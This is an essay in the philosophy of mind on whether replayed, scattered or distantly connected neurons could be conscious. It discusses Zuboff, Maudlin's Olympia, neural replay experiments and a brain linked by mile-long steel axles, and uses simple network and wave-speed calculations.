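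Over the next ten centuries, people keep dividing the brain so that billions can share in the project, until each neuron sits in its own bath, with a cartridge and a keeper who makes sure it fires on schedule. A new generation of Cassanders asks the keepers to preserve at least the neurons' relative positions and the timing of their firing. The keepers jeer at the first request, since no neuron could know where it was in relation to the others. They comply with the second without thinking about it. Zuboff suggests they do so because there would be hardly anything left to program if any neuron could fire at any time. But this is inconsistent, because the project had already decided that the two halves could run on different days.

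Next, it stops mattering which particular neuron does the firing. Keepers routinely replace a worn neuron with a new one of the same type, and even the Cassanders hardly object, since metabolism replaces the matter of any living neuron. A keeper named Spoilar has just made such a swap when another man's bath smashes on the floor. The man will miss a firing due in five minutes, and he asks to take over one of Spoilar's later ones. Spoilar realises that his own neuron, which is of the same type, could do the firing that is due. He first thinks of carrying his bath to the other position, then remembers that position doesn't matter, so the neuron can stay where it is and fire for both of them.

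Spoilar then reasons that one neuron of each type could fire repeatedly in place of all the others like it. Since nothing in the neuron would record the order of its firings, a single firing would be enough for every pattern. And neurons of every type are already firing inside people's heads, so the baths are unnecessary.

A second keeper, also named Spoilar, reaches the same conclusion in a different way. He has threaded his neuron into the middle of a long chain of others and doesn't want to break the chain, so he sends the impulse through all of it, timed to reach his own neuron at the right moment. His neuron now belongs to two patterns at once, and he concludes that its surroundings don't matter either. Later, vandals kill many of the neurons near him. As the keepers bend over their ruined baths, he notices that each of their heads contains millions of neurons of every type firing at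 any moment, so all the firings that the day's program calls for are already taking place there.

Zuboff has both men draw a sceptical conclusion. If so little physical activity provides every possible experience, then the experience of seeing brains and laboratories is no evidence that any exist. But people learned physiology through experiences of that kind, so the neural theory undermines its own evidence once all its conditions are removed. The second Spoilar thinks this is unavoidable "unless Cassander is right, to some extent". Zuboff doesn't say which of Cassander's conditions is the right one. The project collapses, and Zuboff leaves out what people went on to believe about experience, which he says "is another story".

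Restoring causal connection works much better than restoring timing alone. The second Spoilar's argument keeps the timing, since among millions of similar neurons one will always be firing at the required moment. The keepers' neurons may match the program spike for spike, but they don't trigger one another in the order the program prescribes, and a neuron that fires once can't fill thousands of places in a causal chain. The halves couldn't run on different days either. A laboratory could store the right hemisphere's output on Monday and deliver it to the left on Tuesday, but the left hemisphere's output would have to reach the right on Monday, before it had been produced.

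Neurons in separate baths can still be causally connected, because they can act on one another through wires or radio if the engineers get the delays right. So Zuboff's story is a serious problem for anyone who thinks experience depends on the firing alone, but it gives no reason to think that a scattered brain with working links would be unconscious.

### Recording a brain and playing it back

Zuboff didn't address how to build a cartridge. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, a 2022 essay by Gidon, Aru and Larkum, rebuilds his story from laboratory methods that already work on a small scale. A participant looks at a screen and presses a button when she sees a green light, while an apparatus records every spike of every neuron in her brain. This is a long way off, since the largest electrode system they mention has 65,536 channels. The experimenters then play the recording back with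 a voltage clamp, an amplifier that measures the voltage across a neuron's membrane and injects the current needed to bring it to a chosen value. Other researchers have done this at the giant synapse of the squid. They fed a recorded spike back into the first cell, and the second cell responded almost exactly as it had to the original.

The replay overrides everything else that might influence a neuron. The participant presses the button again because the recording drives her motor neurons too. Gidon and colleagues ask the reader to start from the hypothesis that neural firing causes consciousness, and to decide after each step whether the participant still sees green.

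| Step | What the experimenters do | What follows if her experience stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Force every neuron to repeat its recorded firing | The same firing can occur with experience and without it |
| Blocked synapses | Shine light on specially modified receptors, which closes every synapse while the replay continues | Synapses matter even when they have no effect on the firing |
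| Cutting | Sever the visual cortex and leave it in place | A scalpel ends an experience that survived the blocking of every synapse |
| Removal | Take the severed cortex out of her head | Distance matters by itself |
| Scattering | Go on cutting until each neuron is alone | There is a limit somewhere, though the firing is the same on both sides of it |

A reader who never says that the experience has stopped must accept that single neurons in widely separated places can together form a conscious brain. Gidon and colleagues point out that the same steps could include other processes, such as changes in calcium, neurotransmitter release or glial cell activity, if the experimenters record and replay those as well.

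They also contrast their case with Pylyshyn's chips, which preserved the causal relations between neurons. Their own case removes those relations but keeps the biological material, at least until they start cutting it.

Some theories give a reason to think the experience changes or ends at a particular step. Electromagnetic field theories would imply that it survives the replay and the blocked synapses if the field stays the same, but may change when the visual cortex leaves the head. Integrated information theory implies that it ends with the replay, which prevents the neurons from affecting one another. Searle would have to specify which causal powers of the tissue matter before he could answer. Gidon and colleagues think most other theories give no reason of their own to think the experience ends at any step. On global workspace theory, for example, a person is conscious of information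 when the brain broadcasts it widely, and a replay could reproduce the activity of a broadcast exactly. A defender of the theory could add that the neurons must cause one another's firing, but Gidon and colleagues ask what would justify this requirement.

The workspace theory seems to have a fairly simple reason for requiring neurons to be causally connected. Information doesn't reach a neuron that would have fired the same way without it, so replaying recorded firing doesn't broadcast anything. The requirement was therefore part of the theory from the start. It seems harder to justify in a theory that only lists which neurons fire when someone is conscious. But the evidence for such theories comes from brains in which neurons caused one another to fire, so it doesn't show that the same firing would be enough for consciousness if they didn't.

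Gidon and colleagues answer by comparing the brain to other organs. If someone recorded the activity of every muscle cell in a heart and played it back, the heart would pump blood. A replayed stomach would digest food. They ask why a replayed brain should be the exception. The comparison works if neurons produce experience by being active, as heart cells move blood by contracting. But a replay doesn't reproduce everything that depends on activity. Two loudspeakers playing the two sides of a recorded telephone call make all the right sounds at the right times, but nobody is having a conversation. The question is whether experience is more like pumping blood or having a conversation, and the comparison with other organs doesn't settle it.

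The experiment might not settle the question even if someone carried it out, although Gidon and colleagues call it "a plausible and decisive strategy". The experimenters can learn nothing from the button press, because they caused it. They could replay only the visual cortex and leave the rest of the participant's brain free, but her report would then be as weak a test as the one from Moravec's button. Asking her afterwards wouldn't help either, because if the replay alters her synapses as the original activity did, she will remember a green light whether or not she experienced one during the replay.

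Blind patients with electrodes in the visual cortex see flashes and even colours, so artificial firing can play a part in experience, though most of the brain in these patients still responds freely. Gidon and colleagues note that if causal relations are essential, adding more electrodes must eventually reduce what such a patient sees. The question also matters for animal research. Scientists could study severe pain by replaying its brain activity in an animal, which would feel nothing if a full replay removes experience but would be tortured if it doesn't.

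### A replay that changes nothing

A functionalist will say that the participant's experience ended when the replay began, because a recording lacks the dependencies that make up a functional organisation. Maudlin gives this answer to Zuboff in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). Suppose neuron A used to make neuron B fire, so that B would have stayed silent if A had. Once a cartridge drives B, B fires whatever A does. The neurons no longer run the brain's program, so a computational functionalist has no reason to think they are conscious. Maudlin thinks the case could help the functionalist, because it shows that a pattern of firing is not enough to explain experience.

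This reply makes experience depend on things that didn't happen. In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), Gidon, Aru and Larkum look for a case in which nothing else differs. They simulated a tiny visual system on a computer. Five model neurons stood for the visual cortex, each receiving signals from three of the others, and two input nodes stood for the relay between the eyes and the cortex. Green light turned on both nodes, and all five neurons fired. Red or blue light turned on at most one node, which made a single cortical neuron fire. They ask the reader to suppose that sorting colours in this way amounts to experiencing them, or to substitute another computation if that seems silly.

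They recorded the neurons' voltages under green light and replayed them in two ways. A feedforward replay overwrites each neuron's voltage regardless of the signals reaching it, as Zuboff's cartridges would if they drove every cell. A feedback replay monitors each neuron and injects current only to correct departures from the recording. With no light, the feedback replay supplied exactly the current that the missing inputs would have supplied. With red light, it compensated for the one silent input node.

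With green light the clamp injected nothing, because the neurons were already doing what the recording prescribed. They went on exciting one another through their own synapses, just as they would have with the clamp switched off. But with it on, they could do nothing else. If someone had changed the light to red, they would still have behaved as they do for green. Gidon and colleagues therefore call the device a "counterfactual eraser". A computation includes its responses to other inputs, so switching on the clamp changes which computation the network performs. If the experience consists of the computation, it should change or disappear as well, even though nothing in the brain has changed.

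The simulation adds little to the argument. A device that corrects departures will inject no current when there are none, which is predictable without simulating five neurons. The model is more useful for showing that the two kinds of replay differ. The feedforward replay removes both the alternatives and the causal links, so a functionalist can point to the missing links, whereas the feedback replay under green light removes only the alternatives.

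One could deny that the links survive. On a simple version of David Lewis's account of causation, one event causes another only if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. With the clamp on, neuron B would have fired without A, so A no longer causes it to fire. But backups are a general problem for that account. If a second gunman is waiting in case the first one misses, the first still kills the victim, even though the victim would have died anyway. Gidon and colleagues rely on an account that traces the mechanism, which seems better in this case.

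They compare the clamp to a device in a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Someone secretly implants a monitor in Jones's brain that will make him commit a crime if he shows any sign of backing out. Jones goes ahead of his own accord, and the monitor never acts. Frankfurt holds Jones responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. If the monitor were a clamp like the one in the simulation, a functionalist might have to say that Jones acted voluntarily and perhaps felt little or nothing while he did it.

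Integrated information theory also implies that the clamp reduces consciousness, since Φ depends on what the system could do. Gidon and colleagues don't count this against the theory, because it ties consciousness to what a system is, whereas functionalism ties it to what a system does. That distinction keeps the theory consistent, but the implication is still strange. If it is absurd that an idle clamp would reduce someone's consciousness, that is a problem for both theories.

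A functionalist could still reply that the clamp measures every neuron's voltage from moment to moment and compares it with the recording, and that this measuring may affect whether the brain is conscious. That reply is harder to make about Maudlin's own thought experiment.

### Olympia

Maudlin argues that three claims can't all be true. The first is that running a certain program on a certain input is enough for a certain experience, such as a toothache, whatever machine runs it. The second is that nothing can have the experience unless it is carrying out some non-trivial computation. The third is that what a system experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity in it during that period, so an inert object that has no effect on the system can't give it a toothache or cure one.

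He then builds a machine to bring the three into conflict.

1. Start with a computer called Klara that runs the toothache program. It could be made of anything, but Maudlin imagines clockwork. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty.
2. Run Klara on the toothache input and note which trough it uses at each step. Put the troughs in that order. Where Klara returns to a trough, add another one and connect the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
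3. Take Klara away and install a mechanical arm that moves along the row, filling and draining the troughs as Klara did. The arm does this whatever the troughs contain. It is a replay.
4. Put a float in each trough and latch it at the position that matches the expected water level. The arm releases the latch as it passes. If the level is right, the float doesn't move.
5. Next to each trough put a copy of Klara, stopped at the state that Klara had reached at that step. A wooden block between the gears holds it still, and a chain connects the block to the float. If the water level is wrong, the float moves and pulls out the block. The copy takes over, and the arm stops.

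The finished machine, called Olympia, does what Klara would have done whatever anyone puts in the troughs, so it has the responses that a plain replay lacks. By the first claim, it has a toothache when it runs on the toothache input. But during that run the arm carries out every step, while the copies stand motionless with their gears not touching. By the third claim, the copies contribute nothing, so the toothache must depend on the arm. The arm by itself would do the same thing whatever the input, which is hardly a computation, so by the second claim it can't have a toothache.

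Maudlin then makes the difference as small as he can. He imagines a thin piece of metal hung between the gears of each copy, touching nothing. If a float pulled out a wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal, so Olympia has lost its alternative responses and no longer runs the program. On the toothache input, however, everything happens exactly as before. He also imagines the chains slowly rusting until they are too weak to pull out a block. The toothache is supposed to stop at that moment, although no part of the machine moves any differently.

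The same thing could happen in a brain. Perfect recordings of someone's neurons over two periods could match spike for spike, even if the person lost a synapse between the periods, on a neuron that didn't fire in either. A computational functionalist may have to say that the person could have been conscious during the first period and unconscious during the second.

Maudlin asks, "speaking loosely", how the rest of the system could know about the pieces of metal in Olympia's gears. Zuboff's scientists asked Cassander almost the same question, and it led them into absurdity. It is a better question in Maudlin's case, because the metal doesn't change what causes anything that happens. When Zuboff's scientists installed their cartridges, they changed what caused the neurons to fire, and Cassander could point to that change even if no neuron registered it.

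Maudlin says that silicon brains and brains made of water pipes may be conscious for all he knows, and that he can find no reason to trust his intuition that a system of windmills and old beer cans couldn't be. He concludes that running the right program might be necessary for consciousness but is not enough, and that the system's alternative responses must also come directly from its physical activity. In Klara they do, because the gears that would handle a different input are turning anyway. In Olympia, the activity is in the arm and the alternatives are in the copies.

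### Whether unused responses can matter

The most obvious way out is to reject the third claim and say that experience depends on what a system is disposed to do as well as on what it does. Maudlin thinks this is plausible for intelligence, since someone can be intelligent while asleep, but he says a toothache is an event, which begins and ends and is completely present while it lasts. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* mentions an argument from the philosopher Colin Klein that supports Maudlin's view. Anaesthetics presumably block processes that would otherwise have taken place, rather than disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This is slight evidence, because nobody has tested the effect of disabling only the silent neurons, and because Klein himself says in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that it is something of a puzzle how inhaled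 anaesthetics work, since even a chemically inert gas like xenon can make people unconscious.

If we drop the requirement that a computing system be able to respond differently to different inputs, rocks and pails of water may count as computing too, as *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* explains. With enough ingenuity, one can match the successive states of a rock to those of any program. But if we keep the requirement, experience seems to depend on more than activity. Computational functionalists need a condition strict enough to exclude the rock without making Olympia's toothache depend on a piece of metal.

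Some critics object to the way Olympia was built. The arm can do its job only because someone has already run Klara on the same input and recorded the result. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reports Klein's objection that this makes Olympia a kind of oracle machine, a computer that gets some of its answers from outside, and so not the sort of computation that consciousness could depend on. *Conscious Computations* says that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. Both replies seem reasonable, but since Olympia gives the right response to every input, they concede that responding correctly isn't enough and that it matters how the machine does it.

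*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) takes a position in between. It holds that a computer that would malfunction if it got the wrong input can still be performing a computation, provided it checks its state at each step. A system that merely "replays a movie" checks nothing, so it can't be conscious. An advantage of this view is that a machine needs no copies of Klara in reserve for inputs that never come.

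Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, propose a single condition that excludes both the replay and Olympia. A system's alternative responses count only if the parts responsible for them are also helping to produce its present state. Their example is a memory register that a system reads and rewrites at every step. Changing the register's contents would change what the system does next, and the register is in use even when nobody changes it. A replay fails because it has no alternative responses, and Olympia fails because its alternatives depend on idle machinery. (Kanai and Ma describe the arm as the idle part, but in Maudlin's machine the arm moves and the copies of Klara are idle.) The condition is close to the one Maudlin ended with, so it revises functionalism in light of his argument more than it refutes him.

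The condition's implications for the clamp are less clear. Unlike Olympia's idle machinery, which adds alternatives, the clamp removes them. If idle devices don't count, we should ignore the clamp under green light, and the neurons still have their organisation because their own connections are producing their activity. But Kanai and Ma also identify a system's organisation by asking what would follow if someone interfered with one of its parts. With the clamp on, nothing would follow, because the clamp would correct the interference at once.

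A functionalist can reasonably choose the first answer. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped the box. The foam protects the glass without changing it. In the same way, each neuron under the clamp keeps its disposition to respond to its neighbours, and under green light it is responding to them. On this view, the idle clamp makes no difference to the experience, so there is no paradox. This argument doesn't work for Zuboff's young man. His neurons might respond to one another if someone reconnected them, but those responses play no part in what they are doing now.

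## A brain whose signals travel along mile-long axles

Neurons can keep acting on one another at a distance through anything that carries their signals, including a steel axle. Suppose engineers take a living brain apart, keep each neuron alive in its own bath and connect it to its former partners with mile-long steel axles. When a neuron fires, a sensor at the end of its axon detects the spike and triggers a servo, a motor that turns through a set angle. The servo sharply twists the near end of the axle and turns it back. The twist travels down the steel to a device at the far end, which releases neurotransmitter onto the next neuron. That neuron responds by the same rule as before.

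Nobody seems to have published the axle brain before. The closest version is in *Wooden Neurons*, a physics forum discussion in which Meatbot imagines ten-foot wooden neurons that contain clockwork and shoot metal balls at one another. Meatbot thinks a brain made of them would have to be conscious, and another contributor warns that it would run extremely slowly. The wooden neurons replace the cells as well as the connections, whereas the axle brain keeps the cells alive, so Searle and Seth can't object that it has no living neurons. If the axle brain isn't conscious, the reason must be what its connections are made of, how long they are or how much they delay the signals.

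### Longer nerves, cables and radio

The axles are easier to judge if we first consider more familiar connections, beginning with longer nerves. In *Where Am I?*, Dennett imagines surgeons proposing to keep his brain in a laboratory in Houston and link it to his body by radio. They assure him that moving his brain an inch inside his skull wouldn't alter his mind, and that the radio links are "a mere stretching of the nerves". Their reasoning about the nerves between brain and body seems to apply to the fibres inside the brain too.

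Literally stretching the nerves, though, is the worst way to build a large brain. AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain* estimates that the fibres joining the two hemispheres are about ten centimetres long. A signal moving at seven metres per second would cross them in roughly fifteen milliseconds. Fibres vary a good deal in speed, but that is a reasonable working figure for a long connection inside a head. Even at 100 metres per second, which is fast for a nerve, a signal would take sixteen seconds to travel along a mile-long fibre. The brain would consist entirely of living tissue, but its long connections would be about a thousand times too slow.

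An optical cable solves this problem. In *Minds and Material Composition*, Blackmon (2010) imagines moving one neuron inches and then miles outside a brain, with circuits that deliver every signal on time. He points out that nerve signals are so slow that a long optical circuit can match the speed of a short nerve. Each end of the circuit keeps its own store of neurotransmitter, so none has to travel. When the neuron releases some, a mechanism at the other end releases the same transmitter there. The light would arrive early, so the engineers would hold each pulse for nearly all of the fifteen milliseconds.

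Ramezani (2014), in *Causal Event Networks*, imagines something similar with part of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. A device carries the signals several kilometres away at the speed of light and brings them back without changing their content or timing. Ramezani expects the person's experience to stay the same, just as two computers work the same way whether the cable between them is straight or twisted. He says the neurons of the primary visual cortex could even change places, and the person would still see the same scene in the same arrangement as long as each neuron kept its causal relations and timing.

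Ramezani adopts this as a postulate, and the comparison with computers works only if a brain resembles a computer in the relevant way. But anatomy gives the claim some support. The brain processes the left half of a scene in the right hemisphere and the right half in the left, yet people don't see a gap down the middle. So the distances a person experiences between parts of the visual field can't simply be the distances between the neurons that handle them.

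In *Mindless Thought Experiments*, Lanier imagines a surgeon replacing neurons one by one with radio transceivers. Each transceiver exchanges signals with a nearby computer that simulates the missing cell. Once enough neurons are simulated, they can signal to one another inside the computer, and the surgeon can remove the radio links. Lanier retells the thought experiment in *The Soul of The Machine*, adding that each artificial neuron would have to connect with about 7,000 synapses. Replacing 100 to 200 billion neurons at one per second would take between 3,200 and 6,300 years, not the tens of thousands he estimates.

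Lanier moves the mind into a computer to ask whether a rainstorm would be conscious too, since some possible computer would treat the motions of the raindrops as the same program. Distance matters in his thought experiment only because the computer's reply must reach the neurons in time, and radio is fast enough for that even if the computer is ten kilometres away.

A worldwide data network would be too slow for this. Light in a glass fibre takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the other side of the earth, and the equipment along the way adds a delay that varies between messages. The engineers could correct for the variation by stamping each message with the time it should take effect and holding it until then, but this wouldn't help if the message arrived after that time.

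kesslerfa, in *The Consciousness Eye Test*, suggests letting the computers guess. In one of the systems listed there, servers around the world simulate parts of a brain, and each server guesses what signals the others will send and carries on. If the real signal turns out to be close enough to the guess, the server keeps its work. Otherwise it goes back and starts again from the point where it guessed.

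Guessing can hide a delay only when the guesses are good, because each mistake slows the simulation down. If guesses only had to be "close enough", small errors could also make the simulation's history drift away from the original's. The guesses also affect how the parts are connected. Until the real signal arrives, a simulated neuron is responding to something its partner hasn't sent, as in a replay. But the partner's signal still determines whether that response is kept, which is never true in a replay.

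### How long a twist takes

It is tempting to think of a steel axle as rigid, so that the far end turns at the same moment as the near end. But steel is slightly elastic. A twist deforms the metal next to the servo, which then twists the metal beyond it, and so on down the axle. SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, gives the speed of this kind of sideways deformation, called a shear wave, as

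c = √(G/ρ)

where *G* measures the material's resistance to shearing and *ρ* is its density. For steel, *G* is about 80 billion pascals and *ρ* is about 7,850 kilograms per cubic metre, so the twist travels at roughly 3,200 metres per second.

| What carries the signal | Speed | Time to travel 1,609 m | Compared with 15 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves in air | 300,000 km/s | 5 microseconds | 2,800 times shorter |
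| Light in glass fibre | 200,000 km/s | 8 microseconds | 1,900 times shorter |
| Twist in steel | 3,200 m/s | 0.5 seconds | 34 times longer |
| Fast nerve fibre | 100 m/s | 16 seconds | 1,070 times longer |

An axle is therefore much faster than a living nerve of the same length and much slower than a cable. The engineers can delay a signal that would arrive too early, but they can't speed up a twist that arrives half a second after the spike.

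The axle doesn't limit how often the neuron can fire. If it fires every ten milliseconds, the twists travel down the steel about 32 metres apart, with some fifty on the axle at any moment. The far end would need a damper to absorb each twist and keep it from echoing back. A real axle would also lose energy in its bearings, so we assume that something restores the twists along the way. With these additions, every spike gets through in the right order, and delay is the only fault in the signals.

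### Slowing everything by the same factor

Lateness would do no harm if the rest of the brain ran late by the same proportion. A simple model of a network makes this exact. Let xᵢ be the level of excitation in neuron *i*, and suppose that

τᵢ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t − dᵢⱼ))

Here τᵢ is a time constant that determines how quickly neuron *i*'s excitation fades when it receives no input. The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and dᵢⱼ is the delay on that connection. The function *f* converts a neuron's excitation into its output.

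Now take any history x(t) that obeys this equation and stretch it by a factor *k*, so that yᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t/k). The stretched history goes through the same states in the same order, but each stage takes *k* times as long. Its rate of change is 1/k times the original's, so

kτᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −xᵢ(t/k) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t/k − dᵢⱼ))

But xᵢ(t/k) is just yᵢ(t), and xⱼ(t/k − dᵢⱼ) is yⱼ(t − kdᵢⱼ). Substituting these gives

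kτᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(yⱼ(t − kdᵢⱼ))

This is the original equation with every time constant and every delay multiplied by *k*. A uniformly slowed network therefore goes through the same states as the original at 1/*k* of the speed, provided that it starts from the original's past stretched by a factor of *k*.

The model leaves out most of what happens in a neuron, but the reasoning applies to any process with a rate. The engineers would have to divide every rate by *k*, including the rate at which use strengthens a synapse and the rate at which ion channels open at random. Ion channels are the pores in the cell's membrane whose opening and closing produce a spike. The engineers would also have to slow whatever reaches the senses. A brain running 34 times too slowly in an ordinary room would see a cup fall 34 times too fast, and its history would soon differ from the original's.

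If the engineers multiply only the delays, they change the ratio of the delays to the network's time constants, and the network's behaviour depends on that ratio. With a delay of fifteen milliseconds and a time constant of ten, the ratio is 1.5. An axle raises it to about 50 if the neuron keeps its ordinary speed. In *Thought Experiment about Consciousness*, a message-board discussion, someone asks whether consciousness depends on timings. In the model, the pattern of activity depends on relative timings, not absolute ones. Ramezani thinks absolute timing matters to consciousness as well, because on his theory even a uniform slowdown would end it.

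### Two neurons in a loop

A loop of two neurons can show what a partial slowdown can do. Neuron A excites neuron B with a strength of 1.1, and B inhibits A with the same strength. Each neuron has a time constant of ten milliseconds, and each signal takes fifteen milliseconds to travel between them. The function *f* passes on small signals unchanged and levels off for large ones.

If something jolts A above its resting level, B becomes more active and pushes A back down. The push arrives late, so it continues after A has returned to rest and takes A below its resting level. B then becomes less active, and A rises and overshoots again. People overshoot in the same way when they adjust a shower whose hot water takes a while to come through. In this loop each swing takes about 97 milliseconds and is about 30 per cent smaller than the one before, so the two neurons gradually return to rest.

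Whether they settle depends on the delay. On the borderline between swings that shrink and swings that grow, each neuron passes on a swing at exactly the size it received. If *g* is the strength of the connections and *ω* is the swing's angular frequency (2π divided by the time it takes), this requires

g/√(1 + ω²τ²) = 1

The swing must also return to A in step with itself. B's inhibition reverses it, which accounts for half a cycle, so each neuron and the connection leading to it must shift it by a further quarter of a cycle:

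ωd + arctan(ωτ) = π/2

With *g* = 1.1, the first equation gives ωτ ≈ 0.46, and the second gives *d* ≈ 2.5τ, or about 25 milliseconds. The loop settles if its average delay is shorter than that, and keeps swinging if it is longer.

| | Time constant | Delays | After a jolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 10 ms | 15 ms each | Swings every 0.097 s, each 30% smaller |
| Everything slowed 34 times | 340 ms | 510 ms each | Swings every 3.3 s, each 30% smaller |
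| Axles on both connections | 10 ms | 510 ms each | Swings every 2.1 s, each 46% larger at first |
| Axle on one connection | 10 ms | 15 ms and 510 ms | Swings every 1.1 s, each 45% larger at first |

The uniformly slowed loop settles down as the original did, only more slowly. With axles and ordinary neurons, the swings grow until *f* levels off and then continue indefinitely. A single axle is enough to cause this, because only the total delay around the loop matters. Every signal still reaches the right place at its original strength, so the delay alone keeps the loop from settling.

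A real neuron belongs to many loops and receives signals from thousands of other cells, so one late fibre among billions would probably not change anything the person did. The disruption would grow as the engineers installed more axles. Nobody can tell from a two-neuron model how many axles it would take to cause confusion, a seizure or unconsciousness. But a brain with ordinary cells would not have the original's pattern of activity if every connection took half a second.

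### Why living cells can't wait for the axles

The obvious remedy is to slow the cells by a factor of 34 as well, most simply by cooling them. Many biological processes slow by a factor of two or three for every ten degrees of cooling. At a factor of three, a 34-fold slowdown would require cooling a human brain by about 32 degrees, from 37 °C to about 5 °C. At a factor of two, it would require about 51 degrees of cooling, to −14 °C. When surgeons cool patients for certain heart operations, the brain's electrical activity usually stops well before the brain reaches 5 °C.

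Cooling would also produce the wrong kind of slowdown, because it slows some processes more than others. For every ten degrees of cooling, ion channels open about three times more slowly, but diffusion slows by a factor of only about 1.3. If the engineers cooled the brain to 5 °C, enough to slow its channels 34 times, neurotransmitters would cross the synapse only two or three times more slowly. Even if the cells somehow kept firing at that temperature, this would be another partial slowdown.

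So replacing living nerve fibres with mile-long axles one at a time would make the brain malfunction along the way. This undermines applying Chalmers's fading argument to the axle brain, because the argument requires every system in the series to behave like the original. A patient with a million axles might slur her words, have a seizure or fall silent. If she then lost consciousness, a functionalist could attribute it to the change in her brain's activity, and an opponent of functionalism to the steel axles.

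### Changing the order of the work

The engineers can avoid the bad stages by changing the order of the work, for example by slowing the living brain before they touch its connections. Suppose some treatment slows every process in every cell by the same factor, and the engineers raise that factor in tiny steps from 1 to 34, for the whole brain at once. By the scaling result, the pattern of activity stays the same throughout. At a factor of 34, a long nerve fibre takes half a second to deliver its signal, so the engineers can replace it with an axle without any neuron receiving a signal late. They could then replace the other connections one by one, and the patient would never malfunction.

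The engineers could instead replace the cells before the fibres. They would exchange every neuron for an electronic device, as in Chalmers's story, then slow all the devices down together, and finally install the axles.

Slowing the living cells keeps the case interesting to Searle and Seth, but no treatment could do it. It would have to slow diffusion as much as the ion channels, and nothing known about cells suggests a way to do that. Replacing the cells with devices first avoids this problem if the devices can do a neuron's job. But Searle and Seth may think the patient lost consciousness when the devices went in, in which case they could learn nothing about axles from later changes to her connections. Either order produces a slow brain that takes more than half a minute to go through one second of the original's activity.

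Both orders also need care with the shorter connections. AI Impacts estimates that local fibres, which make up about 80 per cent of the brain's wiring, average only 680 microns. At half a metre per second, a signal crosses that distance in about 1.4 milliseconds. The half-second delay of a mile-long axle is about 370 times longer. If every connection had an axle of the same length, the long connections would be 34 times slower than before and the local ones 370 times slower, so the brain would not slow down uniformly. The engineers could give the local connections axles of no more than about 150 metres and run the brain 34 times too slowly, or they could use mile-long axles everywhere, run it 370 times too slowly and hold each signal on the long connections for an extra five seconds.

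A simpler repair is to use shorter axles. A twist travels 48 metres in fifteen milliseconds, so if the sensor and servo together take five milliseconds, an axle of about 32 metres can still deliver its signal on time. The engineers could replace the long fibres in a living brain with axles of that length, one at a time, without slowing any cell. The patient's neurons would stay alive and keep firing as they always had. The local connections could run through cables, since few servos could respond within 1.4 milliseconds.

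This shorter version separates the effect of the steel from the effect of the delay. Anyone who thinks steel is the wrong material for connecting a conscious brain should object to the 32-metre axles too, even though the patient would go on talking and working as usual. Someone who accepts the 32-metre axles but rejects the mile-long ones must think the slower speed matters, or that something else is lost between those lengths. The shorter version doesn't answer people who think neurons have to be close together, since they would already object to 32 metres.

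### Whether distance matters because of electric fields

When a neuron fires, currents flow through the fluid around it and produce a weak electric field, which slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of neighbouring cells. This influence, called ephaptic coupling, doesn't need a synapse, but it fades quickly with distance, so neurons in separate baths would lose it. An objector can therefore say that the axle brain is missing part of the original even if every twist arrives on time.

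In laboratory slices of rodent brain, applied electric fields about as weak as those the tissue produces can shift the timing of spikes. Experimenters have also cut a slice of hippocampus, a region involved in memory, in two. Slow waves of activity crossed the cut while the pieces were touching, but stopped at the gap when the pieces were moved apart. However, the field from neighbouring cells usually changes a neuron's voltage by less than a millivolt, which makes a difference mainly when the neuron is already close to firing. The experiments also used slices, which may not behave like an awake brain. They give a reason to include fields in a careful description of the brain's activity, but they don't show that consciousness depends on them.

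It is hard to get further with evidence from ordinary brains, because the firing and the fields occur together in them. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023), which mentions work by Pinotsis and Miller on consciousness and electromagnetic fields, argues that the field states resulting from brain activity could be just as closely correlated with states of mind as the activity itself. It also argues that a theory of consciousness should explain why one matters and the other doesn't, rather than take the answer for granted. A scattered brain would separate the two, which is one reason the case is interesting.

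The strength of the objection depends on what the fields are supposed to do. If they matter because they affect when neurons fire, the engineers can reproduce their effects. In *Thought Experiment about Consciousness*, aliens separate every cell in a man's brain and carry all the chemicals, fluids and electrical effects that the cells exchange across the gaps. The cells become a mist that the aliens can walk through, and each one goes on as if the others were still beside it. For the axle brain, the engineers would have to measure the current around each neuron, calculate the field it would have produced at its old neighbours, and send that information to electrodes in the neighbours' baths.

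This reply works better for cables than for axles. Neighbouring cells affect one another through their fields almost instantly, and the delay would still be close to zero in a brain slowed 34 times. A cable takes eight microseconds to carry the information a mile, which is negligible compared with the milliseconds over which neurons work. An axle takes half a second, so the electrodes would apply the right field far too late to help. The engineers would have to slow the brain about 5,000 times for half a second to correspond to a tenth of a millisecond of its ordinary activity. They might instead send the spikes by axle and the field information by a cable alongside it.

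McFadden's theory is harder to satisfy, because it requires the fields to merge into one. Electrodes could surround every neuron with the field it would have had inside a skull, but this would produce billions of small fields a mile apart. The neurons would fire as before, so the brain's owner would go on describing her experiences, and McFadden would have to say that she was mistaken. He can explain somewhat better than defenders of integrated information theory how ordinary people avoid the same mistake. He thinks the field in an ordinary brain influences the firing, so the experience can help to cause what people say about it. In the scattered brain, the electrodes supply that influence instead.

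Blackmon considers what lies between the cells for a different reason. He is worried by brains whose neurons fire in the right pattern without exchanging any signals, and he speculates that a mind might consist of the neurons together with whatever medium or field carries activity between them. He also considers whether the signals alone are enough, in which case conscious thought would be "pure energy, appropriately channeled". The axle brain can meet either condition, because its steel axles are a medium that carries energy from each neuron to the next. So a theory can count the connections as part of the mind without requiring the cells to be close together.

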